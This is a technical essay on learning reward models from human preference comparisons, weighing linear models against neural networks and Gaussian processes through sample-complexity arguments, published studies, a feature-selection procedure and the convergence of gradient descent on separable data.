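The EPFL laboratory that supervised the bridge project has since studied how to choose comparisons for a linear reward model. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) begin each round by fitting the weights to the answers so far. They then draw random weights from a distribution around the fitted ones, wider in directions where the data leave more doubt, and train a policy on the drawn weights. The teacher compares an episode from this policy with one from the previous policy. The random draw makes the agent try behaviour that might be good, so the method gets coverage without a special search for it.

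Their confidence region for the weights shrinks at the usual rate and depends less strongly on $\gamma$. In the example with $LB$ equal to 5, the penalty relative to $LB$ equal to 1 falls from a factor of almost 900 to about 30. A version of the method that only explores is guaranteed to produce a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable return after a number of rounds that grows as $d^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how predictable the answers can be. Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by eight, compared with two in the simple calculation, because the method also has to explore.

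A second version of the algorithm collects many pairs of episodes before people compare any of them. It then greedily picks the pairs that would most increase the determinant of a matrix like $\Sigma$, which favors comparisons that differ in directions not yet covered. People can answer a whole batch in parallel.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. A program judged five pairs of episodes in each of 30 rounds, so a run used at most 150 comparisons. Across ten runs, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, a process that required 4.9 million reward lookups. The version that chose its comparisons reached the highest performance with significantly fewer comparisons than the others.

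In the bridge project, by contrast, choosing comparisons by disagreement did not help. The pole-balancing experiment shows that a linear model can do well on very few comparisons when its features suit the task, but the task is easy, the teacher was synthetic, and the experiment included no neural reward model. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks with real human answers.

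### Counting bits

The argument against the network is that 400 comparisons contain too little information to set its parameters. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the teacher provided at most 400 bits. The bridge network's four convolution layers have 114,880 parameters, with 4,096 in the first, if it is a standard layer, and 36,928 in each of the other three. Fixing even one bit of each parameter would take 287 times as much information as the teacher provided. The linear model has only six weights, so the same comparisons provide up to 67 bits for each.

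For a linear model, counting bits gives a sensible lower bound on the number of comparisons needed. In six dimensions, about one random direction in 6,800 has a cosine of 0.97 or more with the true weights, so singling out such a direction takes at least $\log_2 6{,}800$, or about 13 bits. Each answer carries at most one bit, but under the assumptions of the table, an average of 0.865 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain even if the true weights were known. A comparison therefore gives at most 0.135 bits about the weights, and at least 94 comparisons are needed. The table suggests that an ordinary fit to randomly chosen pairs takes about 400.

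The assumption that the answers must determine every parameter is weak for a network. Many parameter settings give exactly the same reward. For example, swapping two channels in a convolution layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the reward. Many other settings give different rewards but still rank all the episodes that matter in the same order. The teacher only needs to supply enough information to find one setting that ranks those episodes correctly.

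A better measure is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data can move the fitted function. It has a standard formula for a linear model with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. If the inputs have variance $s_j$ in their $j$-th principal direction, then

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda}.$$

A model with 1,000 weights might have ten directions with variance 1 and 990 with variance 0.0001. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the ten strong directions contribute 9.9 to the effective dimension and the weak ones together contribute 9.8, for a total of about 20. Starting from small weights and stopping early has a similar effect to the penalty, because gradient descent learns along the strong directions first.

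Neural networks have no formula this simple, but they often behave in the same way. Networks with many more parameters than training examples routinely do well on new examples. For instance, some of Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents played well even though their reward models learned from raw screen images and only 5,500 comparisons. Some large pretrained networks can learn a new task almost as well when training is restricted to a 200-dimensional subspace of their parameters as when it can change all the parameters freely.

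Luo and colleagues tested the effect of network size on a simulated task with two actions and ten inputs. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 units and the number of layers from 3 to 13, which gave between 64 and about 20 million parameters. They trained every network on 16,384 synthetic comparisons and repeated each setting 50 times. As network size increased, the quality of the chosen actions first improved, then stayed about the same over a broad range of sizes, and eventually declined. The broad range of similar results shows that the number of parameters does not determine how many comparisons a network needs.

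So dividing 400 by 115,000 does not show that the bridge network was bound to fail. But 400 answers can select among at most $2^{400}$ reward functions, and anything else the model gets right must come from its design, its starting weights or how it was trained. The designer of the linear model had already supplied the six quantities that matter. The convolutional design supplied some general knowledge about grids, but the network had to learn from the answers that a collapse matters more than the colour of a channel.

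When many different reward functions fit the human answers, networks that match all of those answers but started from different random weights can still disagree about new episodes. This is how the counting argument still matters in practice. A project can check for such disagreement by training several networks on the same comparisons.

### Guarantees for neural reward models

Luo and colleagues prove a bound for neural reward models under very weak assumptions about the true reward. They measure a model by its regret, the average true reward lost when an agent picks the action the model scores highest. The error combines approximation error, which comes from the network's limited ability to represent the true reward, and estimation error, which comes from having finitely many comparisons. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error.

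With a network whose size balances the two, the squared error of the learned reward falls at the rate

$$\lVert \hat r - r^* \rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of inputs to the network, and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of its derivatives that stay bounded. The bound also requires coverage. The comparisons must link all the actions, and no link may be too weak.

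The number of inputs appears in the exponent of the neural model's error bound, so it strongly affects how many comparisons that model needs. In the linear model, the squared error is proportional to $d/n$, so halving it takes twice as many comparisons whatever the number of features. For a neural model and a reward with $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes 8 times as many comparisons with two inputs, 32 times with six, and 128 times with ten. A smoother reward makes the bound fall faster as comparisons are added, but it also increases the constant, which contains $d$ raised to a power that grows with $\beta$.

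There are good reasons to doubt that these multiples describe real networks. Under the formula, halving the error with 1,000 inputs, a modest number for a picture, would take $2^{502}$ times as many comparisons, a number with 152 digits. Yet networks do learn from pictures. Real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and what people care about in them usually has a simple structure. The bound has to cover every smooth function, including ones that no person's preferences would resemble.

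The networks in the theorem are also unrealistically large. For ten inputs, $\beta = 2$ and 400 comparisons, its formulas give about a million units per layer and roughly 10,000 layers. The networks that Luo and colleagues trained had at most 13 layers. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, so it doesn't show how many gradient steps that would take. It covers comparisons of single actions, not of episodes.

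*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison because it analyzes linear and neural rewards in the same framework. Its algorithm explores the environment, has a person compare its episodes with those of a fixed baseline policy, fits a reward model to the answers, and then improves the policy over many steps before asking for more comparisons. The neural network receives the same $d$ features as the linear model, so the two reward models differ only in form. This resembles the control missing from the bridge experiment, but the comparison here is only theoretical.

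The final policy's loss is bounded by a sum of several terms. With $M$ comparisons per round and a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, the terms for errors in the learned reward grow as

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{M^{1/4}} \;\;\text{(linear)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{md}}{M^{1/4}} \;\;\text{(neural)}.$$

The product $md$ is the number of trainable parameters in the network. The network needs $m^2$ times as many comparisons to keep its term as small as the linear one, or 4,096 times as many for a layer of 64 units. Other factors in the neural bound also get worse with width.

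In a sense, this theorem formalises the counting argument. Du and colleagues analyse the network close to its random starting point, where its output is almost a weighted sum of $md$ fixed features. The network is then nearly a linear model with many more features, and the number of comparisons the proof requires grows with the number of features, even if most of them make little difference to the fitted reward.

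With a realistic number of comparisons, the neural guarantee is unattractive at any width. A wider network improves the bound only by shrinking its approximation error, which falls as $m^{-1/16}$, so halving that error takes 65,536 times as many units.

All of these neural results are upper bounds on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller. A larger bound for the network therefore does not prove that it needs more comparisons on a given task. However, networks of this kind can represent linear rewards and many others, so no method can guarantee a lower worst-case error over all of these rewards than the best method can guarantee over linear rewards alone. If the reward is already known to be linear in some given features, ignoring this discards information.

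Du and colleagues' main experiment tests only the linear algorithm. The algorithm has 110 features, one for each combination of 22 states and 5 actions, and its settings allow 2,500 comparisons in each of 30 rounds, or 75,000 in all. The study's main point was that the algorithm can use few comparisons relative to the agent's experience, because it uses each fitted reward for 50 to 200 rounds of policy improvement. But 75,000 comparisons is still a very large number for someone who has only 400.

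### Unclear answers

The number of features is only one influence on the number of comparisons. Luo and colleagues show why clear preferences help, and this part of their analysis applies to any reward model, linear or neural. They assume that in most states the best action would win a comparison by a comfortable margin. More exactly, the share of states in which its winning probability exceeds one half by no more than $t$ is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. A value of $\alpha$ near 0 makes no such assumption, and a value near 1 means that close calls almost never occur. The regret is then at most a constant times

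$$\left(\lVert \hat r - r^*\rVert^2\right)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

If the squared error is 0.01, this expression is 0.22 for $\alpha = 0$, 0.10 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and close to 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The reward model is equally inaccurate in all three cases, but an inaccurate model will usually still pick the best action when that action's reward is much higher than the others'.

In a second simulation, Luo and colleagues made between 10% and 80% of the training answers ambiguous by giving each option a 40% to 60% chance of winning. As the share of ambiguous answers rose, the network's choices earned less reward and the results varied more from run to run.

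People often can't give a clear answer when asked to compare two behaviors. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five participants 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and asked which robot came closer to a reference posture. Participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time when the two robots were about equally far from the posture, but always chose correctly when the difference was large.

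Kadokawa and colleagues then used a simulated annotator with the same weakness to teach the robot various gaits, each defined by two to six target features. The simplest task had two, the height and tilt of the body. Their method trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares it with earlier policies. The new policy gets extra reward for behaving in ways a person could easily tell apart from theirs. When the annotator could see only large differences, a version without that extra reward needed more than three times as many comparisons. Methods that drew both episodes from a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 comparisons because the episodes were too similar.

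All of these runs had the same two target features, so features alone can't predict how many comparisons a task will need. The number of usable answers also matters. Kadokawa and colleagues fit their reward model only to comparisons with a clear winner. If a person was shown 400 comparisons and could not decide on 60% of them, such a model would learn from 160. For six features, under the table's assumptions, the expected cosine would drop from 0.97 to 0.93.

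## Choosing the model by the features available and the difficulty of the task

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but they can't remove all of a linear model's error if no setting of its weights matches what a person wants. A neural network may be able to represent the right reward but still need far more comparisons to find it. The choice between them depends on how large the linear model's permanent error is and whether there are enough comparisons for that error to matter.

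### Approximation error and estimation error

Write $\mathcal{L}(r)$ for the average cross-entropy loss of a reward function $r$ on new comparisons. Let $r^*$ be the person's true reward, $r_{\text{best}}$ the best function in the model class, and $\hat r$ the function that fitting produces. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) - \mathcal{L}(r^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(r_{\text{best}}) - \mathcal{L}(r^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat r) - \mathcal{L}(r_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

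For a linear model, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the reward with the best possible weights. The approximation error depends on the features and on the person, and more answers do not reduce it. The estimation error shrinks as answers accumulate. (If training stops too early, the estimation term also includes the error of an unfinished fit, which more answers would not cure either.)

Some made-up numbers show how the two errors trade off. Suppose a linear model with six features has a total error of $a + 6/n$ after $n$ comparisons, where $a$ is its approximation error. The $6/n$ follows the shape of the linear error bound, which grows with the number of features. Suppose a network has no approximation error and an estimation error of $200/n$. The two are equal when

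$$a + \frac{6}{n} = \frac{200}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n = \frac{194}{a}.$$

| Comparisons | Linear, $a=0$ | Linear, $a=0.1$ | Linear, $a=0.4$ | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.000 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.115 | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.406 | 0.200 |
| 4,000 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.402 | 0.050 |

The network overtakes the linear model at about 1,940 comparisons if $a$ is 0.1, at about 485 if $a$ is 0.4, and never if $a$ is zero. With 400 comparisons, the network is better only if $a$ is above 0.485.

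These figures only illustrate the shape of the trade-off. The 200 could equally be 50 or 5,000, a real network's error may fall more slowly than $1/n$, and a network also has some approximation error.

In the bridge experiment, $a=0$ because the teacher's reward was linear in the six features, so the network could at best have matched the linear model. El Amrani had hoped that a convolutional network would capture human preferences better, but it could not show that advantage with this teacher.

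A linear model can also look adequate early in training and fail later, because its approximation error depends on which episodes the person compares. Suppose a person wants a car to drive at 50 km/h. While the agent drives at 20 to 40 km/h, the person always prefers the faster episode, so a positive weight on speed predicts their answers well. Once the agent reaches 50, the same weight makes it speed up to 80. New comparisons will then lower the weight, but no single weight on speed makes 50 the best choice.

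### What "a simple task" can mean

People may call a task simple because an agent learns it quickly, because its reward is a weighted sum of known features, or because only a few features matter. A task can have any of these properties without the others.

The bridge task is harder for the agent if the blocks are more slippery, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the robots have to build small towers before they can reach across the gap. With Vallat's weights, a tower block that makes one contact and does not narrow the gap gets a reward of −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, while a block placed straight towards the other side gets 0.25. The agent has to accept several small negative rewards before it has any chance of the success bonus of 5.

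The reward, however, is still the same weighted sum of six features, so the linear model's approximation error is still zero. Making the task harder for the agent does not in itself favour a network. It would probably make both reward models learn more slowly, because finished bridges would be rarer.

With a human teacher, the harder task might also need a more complicated reward. A person might approve of a block that adds height at the start but disapprove of the same block on top of a finished arch. None of the six features depends on height or the stage of construction, so the linear model would have to give the block the same value in both cases. A seventh feature, such as the height gained before the structure leaves its support, might fix this.

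A task with only two features can be impossible for a linear model. Suppose a robot carries red or blue parcels to red or blue shelves, and a person wants the colours to match. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the parcel is red and 0 if it is blue, and let $x_2$ be the same for the shelf. A linear reward $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ gives the four possible deliveries these scores:

| Parcel | Shelf | Score | Does the person approve? |
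|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 0 | Yes |
| Red | Red | $w_1 + w_2$ | Yes |
| Red | Blue | $w_1$ | No |
| Blue | Red | $w_2$ | No |

$w_2$ has to be negative for blue on blue to beat blue on red, but positive for red on red to beat red on blue, so no weights satisfy both. If the four comparisons between a match and a mismatch are equally common, the best linear fit sets both weights to zero and gives every answer a probability of 50%. An agent could learn this task almost immediately from the true reward, but the linear model could not learn it from any number of comparisons.

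Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature solves the problem and keeps the model linear in its weights. The reward $-x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ is 0 for both matches and −1 for both mismatches.

A designer who knows which product the task needs can add it with little increase in estimation error, but adding all the products increases the error more. Six yes-or-no features have 15 pairwise products, for a total of 21 weights, so the estimation error in the made-up example would rise from $6/n$ to $21/n$. Thirty such features have 435 products, for a total of 465 weights, which would put the linear model's estimation error above the network's. A flexible model that can find the few useful combinations by itself then becomes more attractive.

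### Flexible models on the same features

The linear model and the network in the bridge experiment had different inputs. Several studies from 2020 to 2022 instead used the same features for each model, which makes it easier to tell what a model's flexibility contributes.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, from 2020, compares a linear reward with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process has no fixed formula for the reward. It assumes that episodes with similar features have similar rewards, and the correlation between two rewards is roughly

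$$k(\Psi_1, \Psi_2) = \exp\!\big(-\theta \lVert \Psi_1 - \Psi_2\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\Psi_1$ and $\Psi_2$ are the episodes' features and $\theta$ controls how quickly the similarity fades. With $\theta = 1$, the correlation is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Each answer therefore changes the estimate mostly for episodes that resemble the two in the comparison. The features describe a whole episode, such as its average speed, so the model does not add up scores over steps.

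The researchers used two simulated tasks. In one, a car responded to another car cutting in front of it, and the reward's four features were the distance to the other car, speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane. In the other, a robot hit a falling capsule into a basket, and the features were how far the capsule flew and how often it flipped. A program that made random errors stood in for the user and answered up to 200 comparisons. Its true reward was either linear or a second-degree polynomial, with new random coefficients in each of five runs. Both models chose their own queries, favouring pairs whose answer was hard to predict but would be easy for the user to give.

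When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process learned better when the true reward was a polynomial. On these polynomial rewards, the linear model's results varied widely between runs because some of the random polynomials were much closer to linear than others.

In the same study, ten people taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and had to learn which shots the person liked from two features, the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward can only rise or fall steadily with each feature, so the shot with the highest reward is always near a corner of the robot's range, even when the person prefers a target in the middle.

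| Reward model, after 15 comparisons | Correct predictions | Rating of its best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, chosen queries | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 74% | 6.9 |

The accuracy figures are coarse because each person answered only five test comparisons, so the gap between 62% and 74% is six answers out of fifty. The ratings are better evidence because they measure the behaviour each person wanted to teach.

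So a flexible model can outperform a linear one after as few as 15 comparisons. Here the linear model had a large approximation error, and a smooth function of two inputs doesn't take much data to learn. If we replace the network's 200 with 10 and the linear model's 6 with 2 in the crossover formula, and keep $a = 0.4$, the flexible model is ahead after 20 comparisons. But Gaussian processes become slow with many features, so they are mainly an option when there are few.

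In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) gave a network a longer list of 30 features of a simulated aircraft's flight and compared it with a reward tree. A reward tree sorts each step by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives every step in the same final group the same reward. The trees had about 20 groups, few enough for a person to read. A synthetic teacher that made no mistakes answered 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

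The table shows how much return the agent lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of what a random policy would lose. A negative value means the agent did slightly better with the learned reward.

| Task | Teacher's reward | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | Weighted sum of three features | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase it safely | Four features, with a preferred distance and an altitude limit | −0.030 | 0.040 |
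| Approach a runway | Eleven weighted features and four penalties with thresholds | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The network's lead over the tree was largest on the task with the linear reward, probably because a tree can represent a threshold exactly but can only approximate a linear function in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the reward becomes less linear, but say that this needs further tests. The experiment had no linear model, so it doesn't show whether networks beat linear models on linear rewards.

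It does show that a large network can learn from few comparisons if its inputs are good. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units. With 30 inputs, that makes about 140,000 parameters, more than the bridge network had in its four convolution layers. It lost almost no performance with 1,000 comparisons, and Bewley and colleagues saw no major drop with 250. But the conditions were favourable. Engineers with aerospace simulation experience had helped choose the features, and the agent did not have to learn to fly at the same time, because it planned its manoeuvres with a model of flight dynamics it had already learned.

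*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) increased the non-linearity of the reward in small steps, which none of the studies above did. It studied transfer between tasks, with agents that learn from numerical rewards rather than preferences. In each new task, the agents estimate how well their old policies would do and follow the most promising one. One method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features, and the other accepts any function of the features.

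In the main test, an agent walked through four rooms and collected objects that were orange or blue and shaped like boxes or triangles. A weighted sum can assign separate values to orange and to boxes, but, as in the parcel problem, it can't represent a preference for only orange boxes and blue triangles. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda generated sets of 300 tasks whose rewards were progressively harder to fit with a weighted sum. When the best linear fit had a mean error of 0.125, the linear and flexible methods collected about the same total reward. At a mean error of 1.625, the linear method collected less than half as much.

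The researchers fitted the linear method's weights to sampled rewards before each task, so the method had little estimation error, and the test comes close to measuring the effect of approximation error alone. But the flexible method also did better in the study's exactly linear tasks, so non-linearity doesn't explain all of the difference. In another test, a simulated car earned rewards for keeping certain distances from three markers. The linear method did worse there than an ordinary agent that learned each task without any transfer, which shows that transfer with a sufficiently bad approximation of the reward can be worse than no transfer.

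### Networks that learned simulated robot tasks

The 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues is the best-known evidence for deep reward models. Its eight robotics tasks ran in a physics simulator, and the labellers received short written instructions.

| Task | What labellers had to prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper | Moving right, then height if the two clips were tied |
| Walker | Moving right, then height if the two clips were tied |
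| Swimmer | Moving right as fast as possible |
| Cheetah | Moving right as fast as possible |
| Ant | Standing upright, then speed to the right |
| Reacher | Keeping the arm's green dot close to a red dot |
| Pendulum | Pointing approximately upwards |
| Double pendulum | Both parts upright and the cart near the centre |

With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. On Ant, human answers worked significantly better than synthetic ones, apparently because labellers were told to prefer upright robots, which gave the agent useful guidance along the way. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one labeller departed from the usual schedule. A researcher answered the comparisons for Reacher and Cheetah, and contractors who did not know the method answered the rest. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons,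 the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. The synthetic results are averages of five runs, but each human result comes from only one.

The reward model was an ensemble of three small networks. For each network, the program drew a sample with replacement, as large as the dataset. It put the three outputs on a common scale before averaging them. It also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, to check each network. With 700 comparisons, that is about 257 for checking and about 443 for training.

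The program also used the held-out comparisons to adjust a penalty on large weights, keeping the loss on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio indicates that the network is memorizing its training answers and needs a stronger penalty. A ratio close to 1 indicates that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit even its training answers.

This success does not show that the tasks needed a network. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that all the true rewards are second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs, and that a simpler method would have been possible if they had cared only about these tasks. A linear model with every input, square and pairwise product as a feature could represent such a reward exactly. It would have 65 weights for ten inputs and 860 for 40. Because 860 is more than the number of comparisons, the larger model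 would need its own penalty. The study did not test such a model.

The researchers chose a network so that the same design would work even when nobody could write down the reward. They used 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips, and 800 comparisons to teach the Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg. They judged these behaviours from videos because there was no true reward to measure. A designer would struggle to list the features of a backflip, let alone combine them into a weighted sum, so the backflip is a stronger argument for networks than the eight standard tasks are.

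### Why did a network succeed there and fail on the bridge?

The robots' reward model had 700 comparisons and the bridge model had 400, but that gap is unlikely to explain the difference between near-perfect results and complete failure. Episode length doesn't explain it either. The robot clips had 15 to 60 time steps, while a bridge episode had at most 15 blocks, so the bridge network had fewer steps to divide the credit among.

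The inputs differed much more. The robot network received quantities such as positions and velocities, and the true reward was a simple smooth function of them. The bridge network had to infer success and failure from a picture.

Christiano and colleagues also trained networks on images, for seven Atari games, and needed many more comparisons. With 3,300 synthetic answers, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and Space Invaders they improved substantially but never matched it. On Q\*bert, an agent with 5,500 human answers did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The bridge picture is much simpler than a game screen, but 400 comparisons is far fewer than 3,300.

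The robot comparisons probably also contained more information. The teacher's answer reflects even a slight difference in speed between two robots, so almost any two clips reveal something about the reward. On the bridge, most of the reward depends on success, which was rare in the early rounds.

The two models were also fitted differently. The robot reward model used an ensemble, a held-out set, an adjustable penalty and rescaled outputs, and it learned from all the answers so far, while the bridge network was a single model that learned from the latest 100 answers.

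No experiment changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The aircraft results suggest that the inputs mattered most, because a network of about the same size as the bridge network learned well from a similar number of comparisons when it received computed features. If so, the bridge network might have worked if its inputs had included "success" and "failure".

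### Missing and neglected features

Roboticists still use linear rewards. The main risk is that a feature is missing from the list, or that it is on the list but the person's answers provide little information about it, and these two problems need different remedies.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with features that are on the list but the person has neglected. Its method starts from demonstrations rather than comparisons. A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may avoid a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot then wrongly estimates how much distance from people matters, and its first few questions are spent correcting that estimate.

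Their method first uses an earlier technique to find neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations, and a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant to the task. It then modifies its probability distribution over the weights by keeping what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discarding what they showed about the neglected ones, and pulling the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It chooses the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, most of the comparisons do too.

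The simulations used two kitchen-like scenes, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard query selection after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a scene where the demonstrator had neglected the distance to a person and the direction a utensil pointed.

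The program can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about. In a study with 12 participants, this explanation and the modified distribution each significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons, and using both helped more than expected from their separate effects. The participants also found the questions easier to answer. However, Merker and colleagues gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test how well the program identifies them.

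Explanations had a drawback in the simulations. If a person looks only at the distance to people, their answers contain no information about how to balance that distance against the other features. With one neglected feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse as more of these answers came in. For someone who can ask only a few questions, it seems sensible to ask about a neglected feature first and then return to questions that involve trade-offs.

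A linear model can't learn about a feature that is not on its list, whichever comparisons people are asked to make. If two episodes have the same feature totals, the model gives them the same score whatever its weights are. One way to test for a missing feature is to find 20 pairs of episodes that have nearly equal totals but look different, and show a person each pair twice, some time apart and with the positions swapped. A person who is indifferent and answers at random will pick the same episode both times in about 10 of the 20 pairs. Fifteen or more would happen by chance only 2% of the time, so it would be good evidence that the person cares about something the model can't express. The test takes 40 answers, a tenth of a budget of 400.

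A positive result doesn't identify what is wrong. The person may care about an object that no feature describes. The features may also capture the right things in the wrong form. For example, average speed can be the same for a car that drives steadily and one that alternates between racing and crawling. Asking the person to explain a few of their choices is probably the quickest way to find the problem.

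If the person can't explain the missing features, a small network can supply an extra one. In the driving study by Katz and colleagues, the network had one hidden layer of 100 units and received the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The researchers trained the network's roughly 600 parameters on 70 comparisons from each of 15 people. They used another 30 comparisons per person to choose the best five of 40 training attempts, and 75 others for testing.

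The extra feature raised test accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% and 21%. The gains were small for people whose choices the four hand-made features already predicted well, and the only person without a gain was the one whose choices they predicted best. The hand-made features already used much the same quantities as the network, so the network mostly corrected their functional form.

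### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down what a person would mention when explaining a choice between two episodes, and check that the program can compute each item. If you can't produce a usable list, go to step 5.
2. Compare the length of the list with the number of usable comparisons. With 400, a linear model can estimate six weights well and 20 moderately well. If the list is much longer, remove the features that matter least or penalize large weights.
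3. Start with a linear model and look at which features actually vary in the comparisons. Ask further questions about any that hardly vary.
4. Show the person pairs with nearly equal feature totals. If the person has consistent preferences between them, add the missing quantity, a product of two features or a preferred value. If you can't tell what is missing, try a Gaussian process on a short list of features, or add one small learned feature.
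5. Without usable features, train a network on the raw state. Plan for at least several hundred comparisons if the state is a list of positions and velocities, and several thousand if it is an image, unless a pretrained network can supply the features.
6. Don't choose a network only because the agent finds the task difficult. Instead, save some comparisons for later rounds, when the agent has begun to succeed.

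## Fitting the model and telling whether it has converged

El Amrani said the bridge network failed because it had not converged. A reward model has converged when further training no longer changes how it ranks episodes. This is hard to tell from the training loss, which can be close to zero while the ranking is still changing, or level off because the learning rate is too small. Even a converged model can produce a useless agent. Someone diagnosing a failed run therefore needs to know what the optimiser was doing, which episodes the model had to learn from, and how the agent used the reward.

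### A loss with no minimum

The linear model's loss is convex, but a convex loss may have no minimum. Suppose the only feature is 1 for a finished bridge and 0 otherwise. In every comparison, exactly one episode has a finished bridge, and a synthetic teacher always picks it. With a single weight $w$, the loss per comparison is

$$\log(1+e^{-w}).$$

This loss falls as $w$ grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent with a step size of 1, starting from zero, brings the weight to 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. The weight keeps growing like the logarithm of the number of steps. But the model ranks every pair correctly after the first step, because the ranking depends only on the sign of the weight.

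The same thing happens with any number of features if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights predicts every answer correctly. A teacher that makes no mistakes and whose reward is a weighted sum of the features always produces separable data, since its own weights fit every answer. Mistakes, or ties between episodes with different features, can give the loss a finite minimum.

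With two or more features, the direction of the weights also matters, and it can keep changing long after the training loss looks converged. Suppose we add a second feature, the distance gained in metres, and a second comparison between episodes that differ only in distance, by 0.1 metres. The teacher prefers the one that got further. Gradient descent then gives the following weights.

| Gradient steps | Weight on finishing | Weight on distance | Ratio (distance to finishing) | Total loss |
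|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 45.7 | 5.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 92.1 | 6.7 | 0.00010 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 138.2 | 7.5 | 0.0000010 |

Both answers are correct from the first step onwards. But after 100 steps the model gives a finished bridge the same reward as a metre of progress, and after 100 million steps the same reward as 13 centimetres. Agents trained on these two rewards could behave very differently.

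The ratio is heading for 10. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that on separable data the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives the preferred option a lead of at least 1 in every comparison. In the example it is (1, 10). Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction, because for weights of a given length it makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

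The loss falls as $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Squaring the number of steps therefore halves the error, as the table shows between 10,000 and 100 million steps. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, confirm that this rate is extremely slow for any fixed step size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) extends the result to step sizes too large for the earlier proofs.

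The maximum-margin direction is a reasonable choice because classifiers with large margins tend to do well on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, but it may differ from the teacher's direction. In the example, any two positive weights would fit both answers, so their ratio depends on the optimiser. Unlike more gradient steps, more comparisons narrow the range of directions that fit.

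### Fixing the length of the weights

El Amrani rescaled the linear weights to a length of 5.40 at every training step. With one feature, this leaves only two possible weights, 5.40 and −5.40, and the choice between them is immediate. With several features, fixing the length gives the loss a minimum that the optimiser can reach in a reasonable time.

The position of this minimum depends on the chosen length of the weight vector. In the two-feature example, the best weights of length 5.4 are 3.4 and 4.2, a ratio of 1.2. With a length of 54, the best ratio would be 5.7. A short vector can't give a high probability to every observed choice, so the fit favours the features that differ most, while a long one comes closer to the maximum-margin direction. El Amrani could copy the length from Vallat's reward, but with a human teacher the length has to be chosen using held-out comparisons. A penalty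 on large weights also creates a finite minimum and requires the same kind of choice.

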